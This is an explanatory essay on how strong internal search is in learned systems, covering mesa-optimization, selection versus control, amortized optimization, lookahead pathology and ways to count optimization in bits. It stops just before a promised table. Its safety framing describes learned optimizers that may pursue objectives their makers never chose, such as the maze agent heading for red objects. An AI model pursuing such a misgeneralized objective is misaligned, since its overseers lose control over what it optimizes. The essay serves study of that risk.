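# Search strength in learned systems, from shallow lookahead to deep search

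## What is internal search, and why ask how strong it is?

Internal search is a process inside a system that generates candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective and picks one that scores well. Chess programs and car route planners work this way, and so do people when they try out a chess move in their heads before playing it. The search in a chess program is easy to find because a programmer wrote it. In a neural network, a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the network learned and whether it includes a search.

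People who work on AI safety care about internal search because a system that searches can find plans its makers never thought of, and it may score those plans by an objective its makers never chose. Much of their discussion has been about whether a given network searches at all. But searches differ greatly in what they can bring about. One may compare three options two moves ahead, while another explores thousands of long plans. Search strength is how much a search can improve on what the system would choose without it.

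### One search in five steps

Suppose a very simple chess program has to move.

1. It generates options. It lists three moves: take a pawn with the queen, castle, or push a pawn.
2. It simulates consequences. On an internal copy of the board it plays each move, and then two possible replies to each, which makes six positions.
3. It scores the results. Its scoring rule only counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9.
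4. It carries the scores back. Each of the three moves needs a single number, which the program works out from the positions that the move could lead to.
5. It chooses the move with the highest number.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Change in material |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Captures the queen | −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Plays elsewhere | +1 |
| Castle | Trades bishops | 0 |
| Castle | Plays elsewhere | 0 |
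| Push a pawn | Takes the pawn | −1 |
| Push a pawn | Plays elsewhere | 0 |

In the fourth step, if the program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, it values each move by its worst outcome: −8 for the queen capture, 0 for castling and −1 for the pawn push. It therefore castles. This rule is called minimax, and classical engines generally use an optimized form of it, according to Butner's *A neural network-based chess engine capable of natural language commentary*. Engines built on neural networks instead blend the evaluations along a line of play. A plain average over the two replies would give −3.5, 0 and −0.5, and the program would still castle.

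Many searches are less tidy than this. *Searching for Searching for Search*, an essay on how one might detect search inside a network, lists ten possible substeps, including merging and regrouping options. It adds that a search can also start from a good outcome and work backwards to the actions that lead to it. People often search over constraints. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of a traveller planning a long trip, who can settle that it involves a flight and a journey to the airport before thinking about anything else. It also notes that strong chess players see familiar groups of pieces as single units, so their candidates may not be individual moves.

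### The 2019 definition

Most later writing on learned search starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under that definition, an optimizer is a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, so the optimizer is the person who designed the cap, not the cap itself.

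Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, is an optimizer on this definition, since it searches through possible settings of the network's weights for ones that do well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network runs a search of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, a term that uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They compare training to evolution, which produced plants, whose behaviour consists of preselected heuristics, and people, who plan, often for things other than having descendants.

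A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective in the same way. In one of the paper's toy examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate competently to the red objects.

The definition works as a yes-or-no test. The little chess program above passes because it has a space of options, an explicit objective (material) and a procedure for picking the high scorer. An engine that examines millions of positions before each move also passes, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. *Searching for Searching for Search* observes that one could describe even a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down", so it might pass too. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, says that attention, the mechanism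 by which language models scan their input and reweight its parts, might technically qualify as search under an objective, though it calls this an unhelpful way to think about attention. Hubinger and colleagues themselves concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

### Depth, breadth and heuristic quality

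The definition leaves three quantities open, and the chess program can go wrong on each of them without ceasing to be an optimizer.

Depth is the number of steps ahead a search goes. In two-player games it is counted in plies, where a ply is one player's move. The program above searches two plies. If it searched only one, it would not consider the opponent's replies, so it would score the queen capture at +1, play it, and lose its queen.

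Breadth is how many alternatives the search considers at a given step. If the program had listed only the queen capture and the pawn push, it would have compared −8 with −1 correctly and still given away a pawn, because the good move wasn't on the list.

Heuristic quality is how closely the quick estimate at the end of each line matches the true value of the position. Counting material is a crude estimate. If the trade of bishops opened the castled king to a winning attack, the count would still be 0 and the program would castle into the attack. With a better estimate, the program would have avoided this without searching deeper or more broadly.

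### Selection and control

In the same month's debate, Abram Demski (2019) raised a different objection in *Selection vs Control*, that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. He distinguished selection from control. A selection process can produce any candidate in its space, get feedback on its quality, and try again. Trying one candidate does not change the value of the next, and only the final output matters. A control process gets only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using its sensors. It can't fly other trajectories to compare them, and every correction changes which trajectories remain open to it.

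The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski doubted that this was the right choice. The definition excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent target represented inside them, and it probably excludes guided missiles.

A chess program is both a controller and a selector. It acts as a controller over the course of a game, since every move counts and none can be taken back, and as a selector between moves, when it can try out many continuations without risk. Demski remarks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. The search itself also involves control, because each evaluation uses computing time, so a good search algorithm has to choose well which candidate to evaluate next.

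He treats the distinction as a matter of degree because the resources needed to evaluate a candidate vary. If checking a candidate takes almost no resources, a system can check all of them and output the best. As each check takes more, the system can make fewer checks, and its candidates have to be good to begin with. If a check takes infinite resources, the system can check nothing and must get its one answer right, which is pure control.

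Demski did not think this argument settled the matter. Game-tree search can't evaluate a move exactly, yet he counts it firmly as selection, and a thermostat with a perfect reading of the temperature is still a controller. He also says the distinction feels to him like one of type, close to the difference between a map and its territory. *Searching for Searching for Search* reports him as describing a continuum, which matches this argument but slightly overstates how far the essay as a whole supports that view. Still, this argument is the part of the essay that bears on search strength. A system can rely on search heavily or hardly at all, and the less it searches, the better its first guesses have to be.

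### Direct and amortized optimization

Good first guesses usually come from work done earlier. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, borrowed a pair of terms from statistics for this. A direct optimizer works out its answer on the spot, for the situation in front of it. An amortized optimizer learns from a stock of past situations and solutions, and when a new situation comes up it returns whatever the learned mapping gives. The expense falls in training, and spreads over every later use (hence "amortized"). In symbols, with s for a situation and a for an action:

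- Direct: a\* = argmax over a of R(s, a), solved afresh for every s, where R is the objective.
- Amortized: φ\* = argmin over φ of Σ L(f(sᵢ; φ), aᵢ), solved once over the stored examples (sᵢ, aᵢ), where L measures error and φ stands for the weights of the network f. The answer to a new s is then simply f(s; φ\*).

The second line has no search at decision time. There is one pass through the network, and the objective R appears nowhere in it.

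With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action, while an amortized one would find the best possible summary of its data, which is only as good as the solutions in the data. In Millidge's chess example, a tree-search program needs the rules and a very large amount of computation, whereas a purely amortized player would have to see millions of games. He also expects that in unfamiliar situations, a direct optimizer given more computing time can produce behaviour unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one depends on how far its network generalizes.

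A stored response can resemble the result of a search so closely that an observer can't easily tell which produced it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a grandmaster with one second to move, who probably runs no real tree search. She relies on heuristics, but years of play, including many slow and explicit searches, shaped them, so her move approximates what a search would have found. NicholasKees and janus describe the reverse case, in which a short program that searches through future moves might converge on the same openings as a thick memorized book, which is larger but faster to use.

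The strongest game-playing systems have combined amortized computation with search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a network's quick guesses to decide where to start its tree search and to estimate the value of the positions it reached. The network's amortized computation supplied the heuristic quality, and the search added depth and breadth.

Switching off the search gives some idea of how much the stored part can do alone. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, the network of the later AlphaGo Zero rates about 3,000 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it plays its first choice after a single pass. That is roughly 100 points below the version of AlphaGo that soundly beat the professional Fan Hui. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the figure as 3,055 and places it above the best human players. The forum reply places it at or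 near professional level, which fits the comparison with the Fan Hui version better.

Millidge recast the question of mesa-optimizers in these terms. Amortized training might, for some problems, produce a direct optimizer inside the network, because solving the problem directly is the best way to get the answers right. He thought this was hard for the networks of the time, since one pass has a fixed length and no loops, but more plausible when a model can write down intermediate results and read them back. He also thought people do both, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a reader's summary of his essay, goes further and treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum.

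### "A question of degree"

An exchange from 2019 had already reached a similar conclusion. In "Conditions for Mesa-Optimization", which is about when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues argued that chess, Go and shogi are too varied for fixed heuristics. A network that learned to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

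A commenter disagreed, arguing that search helps only a system that can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that would be. AlphaZero (the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also played chess and shogi) was given the rules of the game, which served as a perfect simulator. The systems that played the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator to search with, and they did well without AlphaZero's approach. He thought a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play good chess with enough capacity and training, and that AlphaZero with its tree search switched off might already be an example.

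Evan Hubinger, answering for the paper, largely accepted the example. He believed that AlphaZero without its search played at about the level of an International Master, the chess title below grandmaster. He was working from memory, and the published figure that people in the other thread could point to was for Go. He suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would need to do more to match the full system. On the broader point, he wrote that it was "just a question of degree": in a diverse enough environment, heuristics do pretty well, adding optimization does better, and more optimization does better still. This left open what "perform well" means and how much tree search counts as tree search.

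The commenter did not think this settled the disagreement. He claimed that heuristics suffice for any level of performance, and that if a network turned out to be running something like a tree search, a larger one with the same training might well stop searching. Another participant then devised a game to refute him. Players take turns adding an "A" or a "B" to a string, and after each turn a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the string with an output that looks random. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides the winner. There is no pattern for a heuristic to use, so the way to play well is to try the possible continuations.

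He accepted the game as a counterexample and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he admitted he couldn't define. He may have conceded too quickly, because ten two-way choices from a fixed starting string make only 1,024 possible games, and a network could memorize all of them. The counterexample holds for the variant that starts from a random string, where no lookup table could be large enough.

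The dispute is therefore about how much a larger store of heuristics can replace search, and on which tasks. Neither side had measured how much search happens inside a network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* later argued for the strongest form of the graded view, in which each successive language model does a bit more internal search than the last, within a messy stack of heuristics, and there is no threshold at which a model starts searching. This argument too rests mostly on how the networks are built, and the essay offers predictions that others could use to test it.

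If search comes in degrees, a researcher learns little from finding that a network searches without also measuring how strong the search is. Hubinger and colleagues describe optimization in bits, counting how many times a process halves the space of options, but nobody can determine that number just by looking at a network. Safety researchers came to the subject because they wanted to know whether there is a level of search strength below which a search for the wrong thing can do little harm and above which it can do a great deal.

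## How do depth, breadth and heuristic quality combine?

Depth and breadth share a limited amount of computing time. A search that considers b options at each step and looks d steps ahead reaches b^d end positions. If every chess position has 30 legal moves, a fairly typical number, a program that tries every move four plies ahead has to score 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. Each further ply multiplies that number by 30, so a twelve-ply search would have to score more than 5 × 10¹⁷ positions.

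If the program keeps only three moves at each step, searching twelve plies requires examining 3¹² = 531,441 positions, fewer than the full search to four plies. For about the same work, it can therefore examine every line of play for two moves by each side, or a small selection of lines for six moves by each side.

Alpha–beta pruning, a standard technique in classical engines, chooses the same move as full minimax but searches less, because it skips lines that can't affect the choice. The amount of search still grows exponentially with depth, and Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, observed that searching a large game tree completely is usually infeasible even with this technique. To search twelve plies instead of four, a program has to discard moves that might have been good.

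### What pruning costs

Suppose a program cuts 30 moves to three at each ply, and each cut keeps the right move with probability 0.95. The right line then survives twelve cuts with probability 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. Nearly half the time, the program's tree doesn't contain the right line, and better scoring can't recover it. To keep the right line 95% of the time over twelve plies, each cut would have to keep the right move about 99.6% of the time. A program that picked its three moves at random would keep the right line about once in a trillion tries.

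This calculation treats every cut as equally dangerous, but in chess the danger varies by position. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, sampled thousands of chess positions and treated the results of deep searches by Stockfish, a very strong engine, as the truth. For each position they calculated the share of alternative moves that would turn a won position into a lost one. In about 40–50% of positions that share was above 0.9. Later in the game, it was below 0.1 in most of the remaining positions, so nearly any move would avoid a loss.

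So dropping the best move often does no harm, but in some positions it loses the game. A program that could tell these positions apart would do better to keep two moves where the choice matters little and twenty where it is critical than to keep three everywhere.

### Proposing and scoring

Here, "heuristic" refers both to proposing which options to examine and to scoring the positions where the search stops. Scoring is harder because the scorer has to rank the good move above the rest, while the proposer only has to include it somewhere on a short list. However, searching deeper can correct a bad score but can't recover a move that was left off the list.

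Monte-Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, separates the two jobs. Its most common version, UCT, grows a tree one position at a time. At each step down the tree it follows the option with the highest value of

average score so far + c × √(ln N / n),

where N counts the visits to the current position, n counts the visits to the option, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for options that the search has neglected. Say that move A has averaged 0.6 over 80 visits and move B has averaged 0.5 over 20. With c = 1, A gets 0.84 and B gets 0.98, so the search looks at B next. With c = 0.1, A gets 0.62 and B gets 0.55, and the search goes deeper into A. The constant therefore shifts effort between breadth and depth.

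UCT scores each new position its descent reaches and averages that score into every position along the path. Nguyen and Ramanujan explain that the score can come from random games played to the end, a hand-written formula or a neural network. The scores also decide where UCT searches next, so a poor scorer soon guides the search poorly too. In earlier experiments that they review, UCT tended to misjudge "shallow traps", positions where the opponent has a short forced win. Such a trap may depend on a single reply among many, and averaging over all the replies hides it.

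### Two limiting cases

If the scoring rule were perfect, a depth of one would be enough. The program would play each candidate move on its internal board, read off the true value of the resulting position and choose the move with the best value. The right move would still need to be among the candidates.

At the opposite extreme, a program that searches every line to the end of the game needs no scoring rule, because the rules determine who has won. It labels the final positions and works backwards to the present one. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) calls this Zermelo's algorithm and treats it as the computational extreme of lookahead. It is practical for noughts and crosses but far from practical for chess.

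Practical searches fall between these cases, and depth and accurate scores can substitute for each other within limits. But the search also has to pass its scores back up the tree sensibly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that in one family of artificial games, where every wrong move by the winning side loses, UCT can get worse with more search even when its scores are perfect. If c is large enough, the neglect bonus outweighs the scores, and the search spreads its visits regardless of quality. Each move's average then reflects the proportion of winning positions below it, and far enough down, that proportion is nearly the same for good and bad moves.

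The theorem requires an extreme setting. With a budget of 1,000 positions, c would have to be about 8,500 in games whose values are all +1 or −1. The experiments are more worrying in practice because the same decline appeared under a wide range of conditions.

### More candidates or a better score

The tradeoff between breadth and scoring accuracy has an exact solution in a simple case. A search has n candidates, whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These values are hidden, but each candidate has a score, also normally distributed, whose correlation with true value is r. The search picks the candidate with the highest score.

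If the scores have the same mean and spread as the true values, candidates with a score of s have an average true value of r × s. The chosen candidate has the highest of n scores. Its expected true value is therefore

r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Correlation r | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
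|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

A search with a good score (r = 0.9) and 10 candidates gets 1.39. This is better than a search with a mediocre score (r = 0.5) does with 100 candidates, but worse than it does with 1,000. The mediocre search needs a little over 200 candidates to match 1.39.

Better scoring raises the result in proportion to r, but each extra candidate adds less than the last, because the expected maximum never exceeds √(2 ln n). Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates improves the result by 29%, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 improves it by 80% at any n. With r = 0.1, matching the good score's 1.39 would take more than 10⁴¹ candidates.

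The better search depends on how long each score takes to compute. In the same computing time, 10 accurate scores give a better result than 100 mediocre ones but a worse result than 1,000, so the accurate score is the better choice if it takes ten times as long to compute, but not if it takes a hundred times as long. Looking a few plies ahead before scoring a move is one way to use extra computation to raise r.

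The example favors breadth by assuming that score and value stay related in the same way among the highest-scoring candidates, so that adding candidates never does harm. A real proxy objective may not behave like that. The example also assumes that looking further ahead raises r, which is usually true in chess but not in some other settings.

### When looking deeper makes a choice worse

A search that stops at a fixed depth can choose a move that only postpones a loss because the loss then falls outside the search. Suppose a program searches two plies and counts material, with a bishop worth 3 and a pawn worth 1. Its bishop is trapped. If it makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop, for a score of −3. But the program can push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen. The opponent's best reply is to take the pawn, which scores −1, and the search stops there. The program therefore pushes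 the pawn, loses the bishop anyway, and ends up down 4 instead of 3.

Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. A four-ply search would catch the mistake, unless the program had a second pawn to throw away the same way. Then it would find a line that scores −2 after four plies, give up both pawns and finish down 5. Extra depth only moves the horizon further off, and in this case the deeper search loses more material. Programmers reduce the problem by searching further along lines where captures or threats are still pending.

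The horizon effect causes errors in particular positions, but around 1980 researchers found whole games in which deeper search makes decisions worse on average. Don Beal built a simple mathematical model to show why minimax works. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he was surprised to find that the values carried back up the tree were slightly less trustworthy than the raw heuristic values. Independently, Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes the decision more and more random, a phenomenon he called pathology.

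To show that it could occur in an actual game, Nau used one that Judea Pearl had designed for studying the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of squares, each holding a 1 or a 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau's scoring rule counted the 1s still on the board, and he calculated how often a minimax search would find the winning move when exactly one of the two moves wins.

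With fifteen moves to go, a one-ply search chose correctly 58.8% of the time, a ten-ply search 53.8%, and a thirteen-ply search 50.1%, no better than chance. A fourteen-ply search chose correctly 100% of the time because it reached positions whose outcome was certain. Nau couldn't check longer games because the computer crashed after his program had run for about 48 hours on a sixteen-move game.

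### Why errors grow, and why they usually don't in chess

A simplified version of Pearl's game shows the mechanism. The player who moves last is Max, and the other is Min. The scoring rule labels each position a win or a loss for Max, and it mislabels a small fraction e of positions, with independent errors. The search then uses these labels to evaluate a position one level up, where Max chooses between two moves.

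- If both moves lose, the position looks like a win when the rule misreads either of them. The chance of error is about 2e.
- If exactly one move wins, the position looks like a loss when the rule misreads that move. The chance of error is about e.
- If both moves win, the rule has to misread both, and the chance is only e².

Nau set the share of 1s at about 38%, which keeps the game balanced between the players. At that setting, about 76% of the positions that Max is winning have only one winning move. Backing values up through Max's choice therefore doubles false wins and multiplies false losses by about 0.76. Min's choice one level higher doubles false losses and multiplies false wins by about 0.76. Over the two plies, both kinds of error grow by a factor of about 2 × 0.76, or 1.53.

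A deeper search scores positions closer to the end of the game, where the scoring rule is more accurate. Deeper search helps only if this gain in accuracy exceeds the growth in error that comes with depth, and far from the end of Pearl's game the gain is much too small. One-ply choices are wrong about 41% of the time with fifteen moves to go and still about 38% of the time with thirteen to go.

The same calculation suggests why deeper search helps in most real games. Over two plies, the error grows by a factor of twice the share of winning positions that depend on a single move. If that share is below one half, errors shrink as the search backs values up the tree, so searching deeper helps. At a share of 10%, two plies would cut the error to a fifth. Unlike in Pearl's game, where neighbouring positions are unrelated, a strong position in chess usually leads to other strong positions, so when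 one move wins, others often win too.

Nau tested this idea by changing how the board is filled while keeping the moves and the scoring rule the same. In his modified game, each branch of the tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a final square holds a 1 if the values along its path add up to more than zero. As a result, positions that share most of their path have similar strength. With fourteen moves to go, the pathology disappeared, and correct choices rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a twelve-ply search.

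That is good evidence that correlation is enough to prevent pathology, though there may be other ways to prevent it. In these artificial games, wins appear only at the very bottom of the tree. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) found that a program that recognized wins only there behaved pathologically, while one that could recognize them at various levels did not. Chess resembles the second case, since checkmate can come early or late. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) cites work showing that a more realistic model of the scoring errors might be enough to remove the pathology.

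Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought these explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology is worst when each step has many options, when nearby positions differ a lot in value, and when the scoring rule can give only a few distinct scores.

Nau and colleagues found situations where searching deeper leads to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. They concluded that this pathology is more common than people had thought. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games that benefit from deeper search overall probably contain regions where it does harm. This fits the finding that many chess positions have very few moves that hold the win. *Thinking Too Much* calls the pathology a practical problem in planning a route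 through a map, where there is no opponent, whereas in two-player games it had mostly been of theoretical interest.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

A chess program can compute exactly how each move changes the board, but a robot, or a program learning an unfamiliar video game, has to estimate the effects of its actions from experience. If its model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a twelve-step forecast will be entirely correct only 54% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for pruning.

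Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out what this implies for depth in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They measured the planning horizon with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A planner with γ = 0.9 plans about 10 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.99 about 100. The task has its own discount factor, γ_eval, for evaluating results, but the planner may use a smaller one.

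Their explanation is that a long horizon allows overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) can be optimal, whatever the model predicts about later events. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model, so quirks in the data are more likely to make a bad one look best. A task with 10 situations and 2 actions has 1,024 possible policies. For a large enough γ, the theorem guarantees that at least 256 of them could each be optimal under some model.

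They then prove a limit on the loss, meaning how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n ].

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best horizon therefore tends to be intermediate and to lengthen as data accumulates.

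An upper limit describes only the worst case, so Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments. They generated 1,000 random tasks with γ_eval = 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed well below 0.99 even with 50 records.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to game-playing programs, they ran UCT with an accurate simulator on RockSample, a standard test problem whose episodes last hundreds of steps. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and that depth increased as the number of simulated sequences rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Even with a perfect model of the rules, a planner can do worse by searching deeper if it has too few samples to evaluate what it finds there.

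Newer systems show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a learned model for control tasks that replans after every step. On all four tasks tested, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the system's usual horizon of 6, and planning took more than three times as much computation. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, also found support for shorter horizons, especially when the planner can observe only part of its situation.

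The best depth can also vary within a single task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a method that learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable.

One-step accuracy appears to be a poor guide to how well a model supports a long plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one navigation task, using the same planner and the same episodes. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error performed worst on distant goals. One suggested reason is that this version led the planner towards near-maximal actions, which the objective did not penalize until the end of the plan. However, the versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three versions are too few to separate the explanations.

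### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) asked how to allocate a limited number of samples across an infinite tree. Each sample shows whether one node's expected reward is high or low, and each node's is high with probability p. The planner chooses all the nodes to sample before seeing any results, then follows the path with the highest total expected reward.

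When p was one half, the best policy was to consider two branches at every point and go as deep as the budget allowed. With 1,000 looks, two branches fill eight levels of the tree and most of a ninth, while ten branches fill only two levels and most of a third. A single branch goes deepest but leaves the planner no choice, so on average the planner gains nothing.

Broad search did better than deep search only when good outcomes were rare and the budget was small. If each option has a 1% chance of being good, two branches include at least one good option about 2% of the time, and a hundred branches about 63% of the time. Even under those conditions, the exact number of branches made little difference.

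The preference for depth depends on the set-up. Here, rewards add up along the path, so a longer path can collect more of them, whereas a chess game has a single result at the end. And a planner that chooses in advance which nodes to examine can't switch to another branch when one turns out badly.

In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) model a planner that decides after every look whether to take another, and where, or to stop and act. Each look carries a fixed penalty, and the best strategy maximizes the reward from the final plan minus the total penalty.

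They worked out this strategy for trees with four separate paths of five steps each. If large gains and losses occur only on the first step of a path, the planner should check all the first steps before going deeper. If they occur only on the last step, it should follow one path to its end before trying another. If they can occur anywhere, it should keep extending whichever path looks best so far. Each of these simple rules was close to optimal in its own setting and clearly worse in the other two. The shape of the tree and the cost of a look were the same throughout, so the best split between depth and breadth depended on where large gains and losses could occur.

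### One scale or a partial order?

The two chess searches use about the same amount of computation, but which is stronger depends on the positions they face. The broad search covers all 30 moves to four plies, and the narrow search covers three moves to twelve plies. If the winning move looks terrible and pays off two plies later, the broad search will find it and the narrow one has probably discarded it. If the win takes ten natural-looking plies, the narrow search has the better chance. Hubinger's remark that internal search is "a question of degree" suggests a single scale from weak to strong, but these two searches don't fit on one.

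A more modest ranking places one search above another only if it is at least as good on depth, breadth and heuristic quality, and better on at least one. This is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked, and a higher-ranked search can still play worse. In Pearl's game, the deeper search plays worse than the shallow one, although both have the same breadth and scoring rule.

Searches can be ranked reliably only by their results on a task. If the task and the system's choice without search are fixed, each search has an average improvement, and these averages can be ranked on one scale. Across many tasks, one search ranks above another only if it does at least as well on all of them. Heuristic quality makes this condition hard to meet, since a scoring rule with a correlation of 0.9 in chess may have a correlation of zero in Go. A count in bits that depended only on the number of candidates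 would be the same for both games and so would not reflect this difference.

Averaging over a chosen set of tasks can put every search on one scale, but then the choice of tasks can decide the order. So search strength is a continuum in that it comes in many degrees, but no single ranking holds for every task. The pairs that are hard to rank are mostly fairly evenly matched. A modern chess engine, by contrast, will outplay a program that compares three moves two plies deep in practically any position where the choice of move matters.

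## Can search strength be counted in bits?

A ranking by results would be more useful with a unit that worked across tasks. In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed one based on how unlikely a result would have been if nothing had been optimizing for it. He developed the idea a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities that those outcomes would have with no optimizer at work. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

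−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline probability. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the best is worth 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is that good. The second best is worth 2 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to hitting a one-in-a-million target.

The logarithm also lets us add the bits from independent tasks. A system that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) in one task and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) in another has hit a one-in-32 target (5 bits) overall.

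When an action has uncertain results, MacDermott and co-authors (2023) average the bits over its possible outcomes and call this average the action's expected optimization power (*Towards Measures of Optimisation*). Under this measure, doing nothing scores above zero. A random pick from the eight outcomes averages 1.09 bits, because it sometimes lands on a good one and never scores below 0.

### Three counts for the best of ten

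Best-of-n is the simplest search to measure. It draws n candidates from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 10, the score is perfectly accurate and no two candidates tie. At least three reasonable ways to count the bits give different answers. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results.

**Number of candidates.** The search singles out one candidate from ten, and log₂(10) = 3.32 bits.

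**Expected optimization power.** The best of ten candidates is in the top tenth of the baseline only 65% of the time, but it is in the top hundredth almost 10% of the time, and each of those draws counts for more than 6.6 bits. The average optimization power over all draws is H₁₀/ln 2 = 4.23 bits, where H₁₀ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93 is the tenth harmonic number.

**KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution q has moved from another, p:

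D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂[q(x)/p(x)].

Each logarithm measures the factor by which the search has changed an outcome's probability. The sum is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities after the search. It is zero only if the search has not changed any of the probabilities.

For best-of-n, let v be the share of the baseline that a candidate beats. Under the baseline, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The search makes each value of v more or less likely by a factor of n × vⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n candidates could be the winner and the other n − 1 all have to fall below it. The natural logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln v, and ln v averages −1/n for the winner. So the divergence is

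ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). With ten candidates this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, or 2.02 bits.

| Candidates | log₂ n | Expected optimization power | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 7.48 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.80 | 8.52 |

When the number of candidates, n, is large, expected optimization power is about 0.83 bits above log₂ n, and the KL divergence is about 1.44 bits below it. Doubling n adds about one bit to every measure. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal for weak searches but much less for strong ones.

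The KL formula also assumes that there are no ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper limit. If a language model can give just two answers, one right and one wrong, each half the time, the best of ten is almost always right. But the divergence is only 0.99 bits, because it can't exceed one bit when the model starts with two equally likely answers.

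The direction of the divergence also matters. A table in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the divergence of the baseline from the search, rather than of the search from the baseline, as n − 1 − ln n, which comes to 9.66 bits for ten candidates. A claim that a search "applies four bits" therefore means little without its formula.

### What a noisy score does

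All these counts assume that the search can identify the best candidate. Suppose instead that it picks the longest of ten answers, and that length is unrelated to quality. It still compares ten candidates, so log₂ n is still 3.32, and it still shifts the distribution of answers by 2.02 bits, towards long ones. But the chosen answer is, on average, no better than a random pick.

The next table shows this for the bell-curve example, in which a score has correlation r with true value. The figures for r = 0.5 are numerical approximations.

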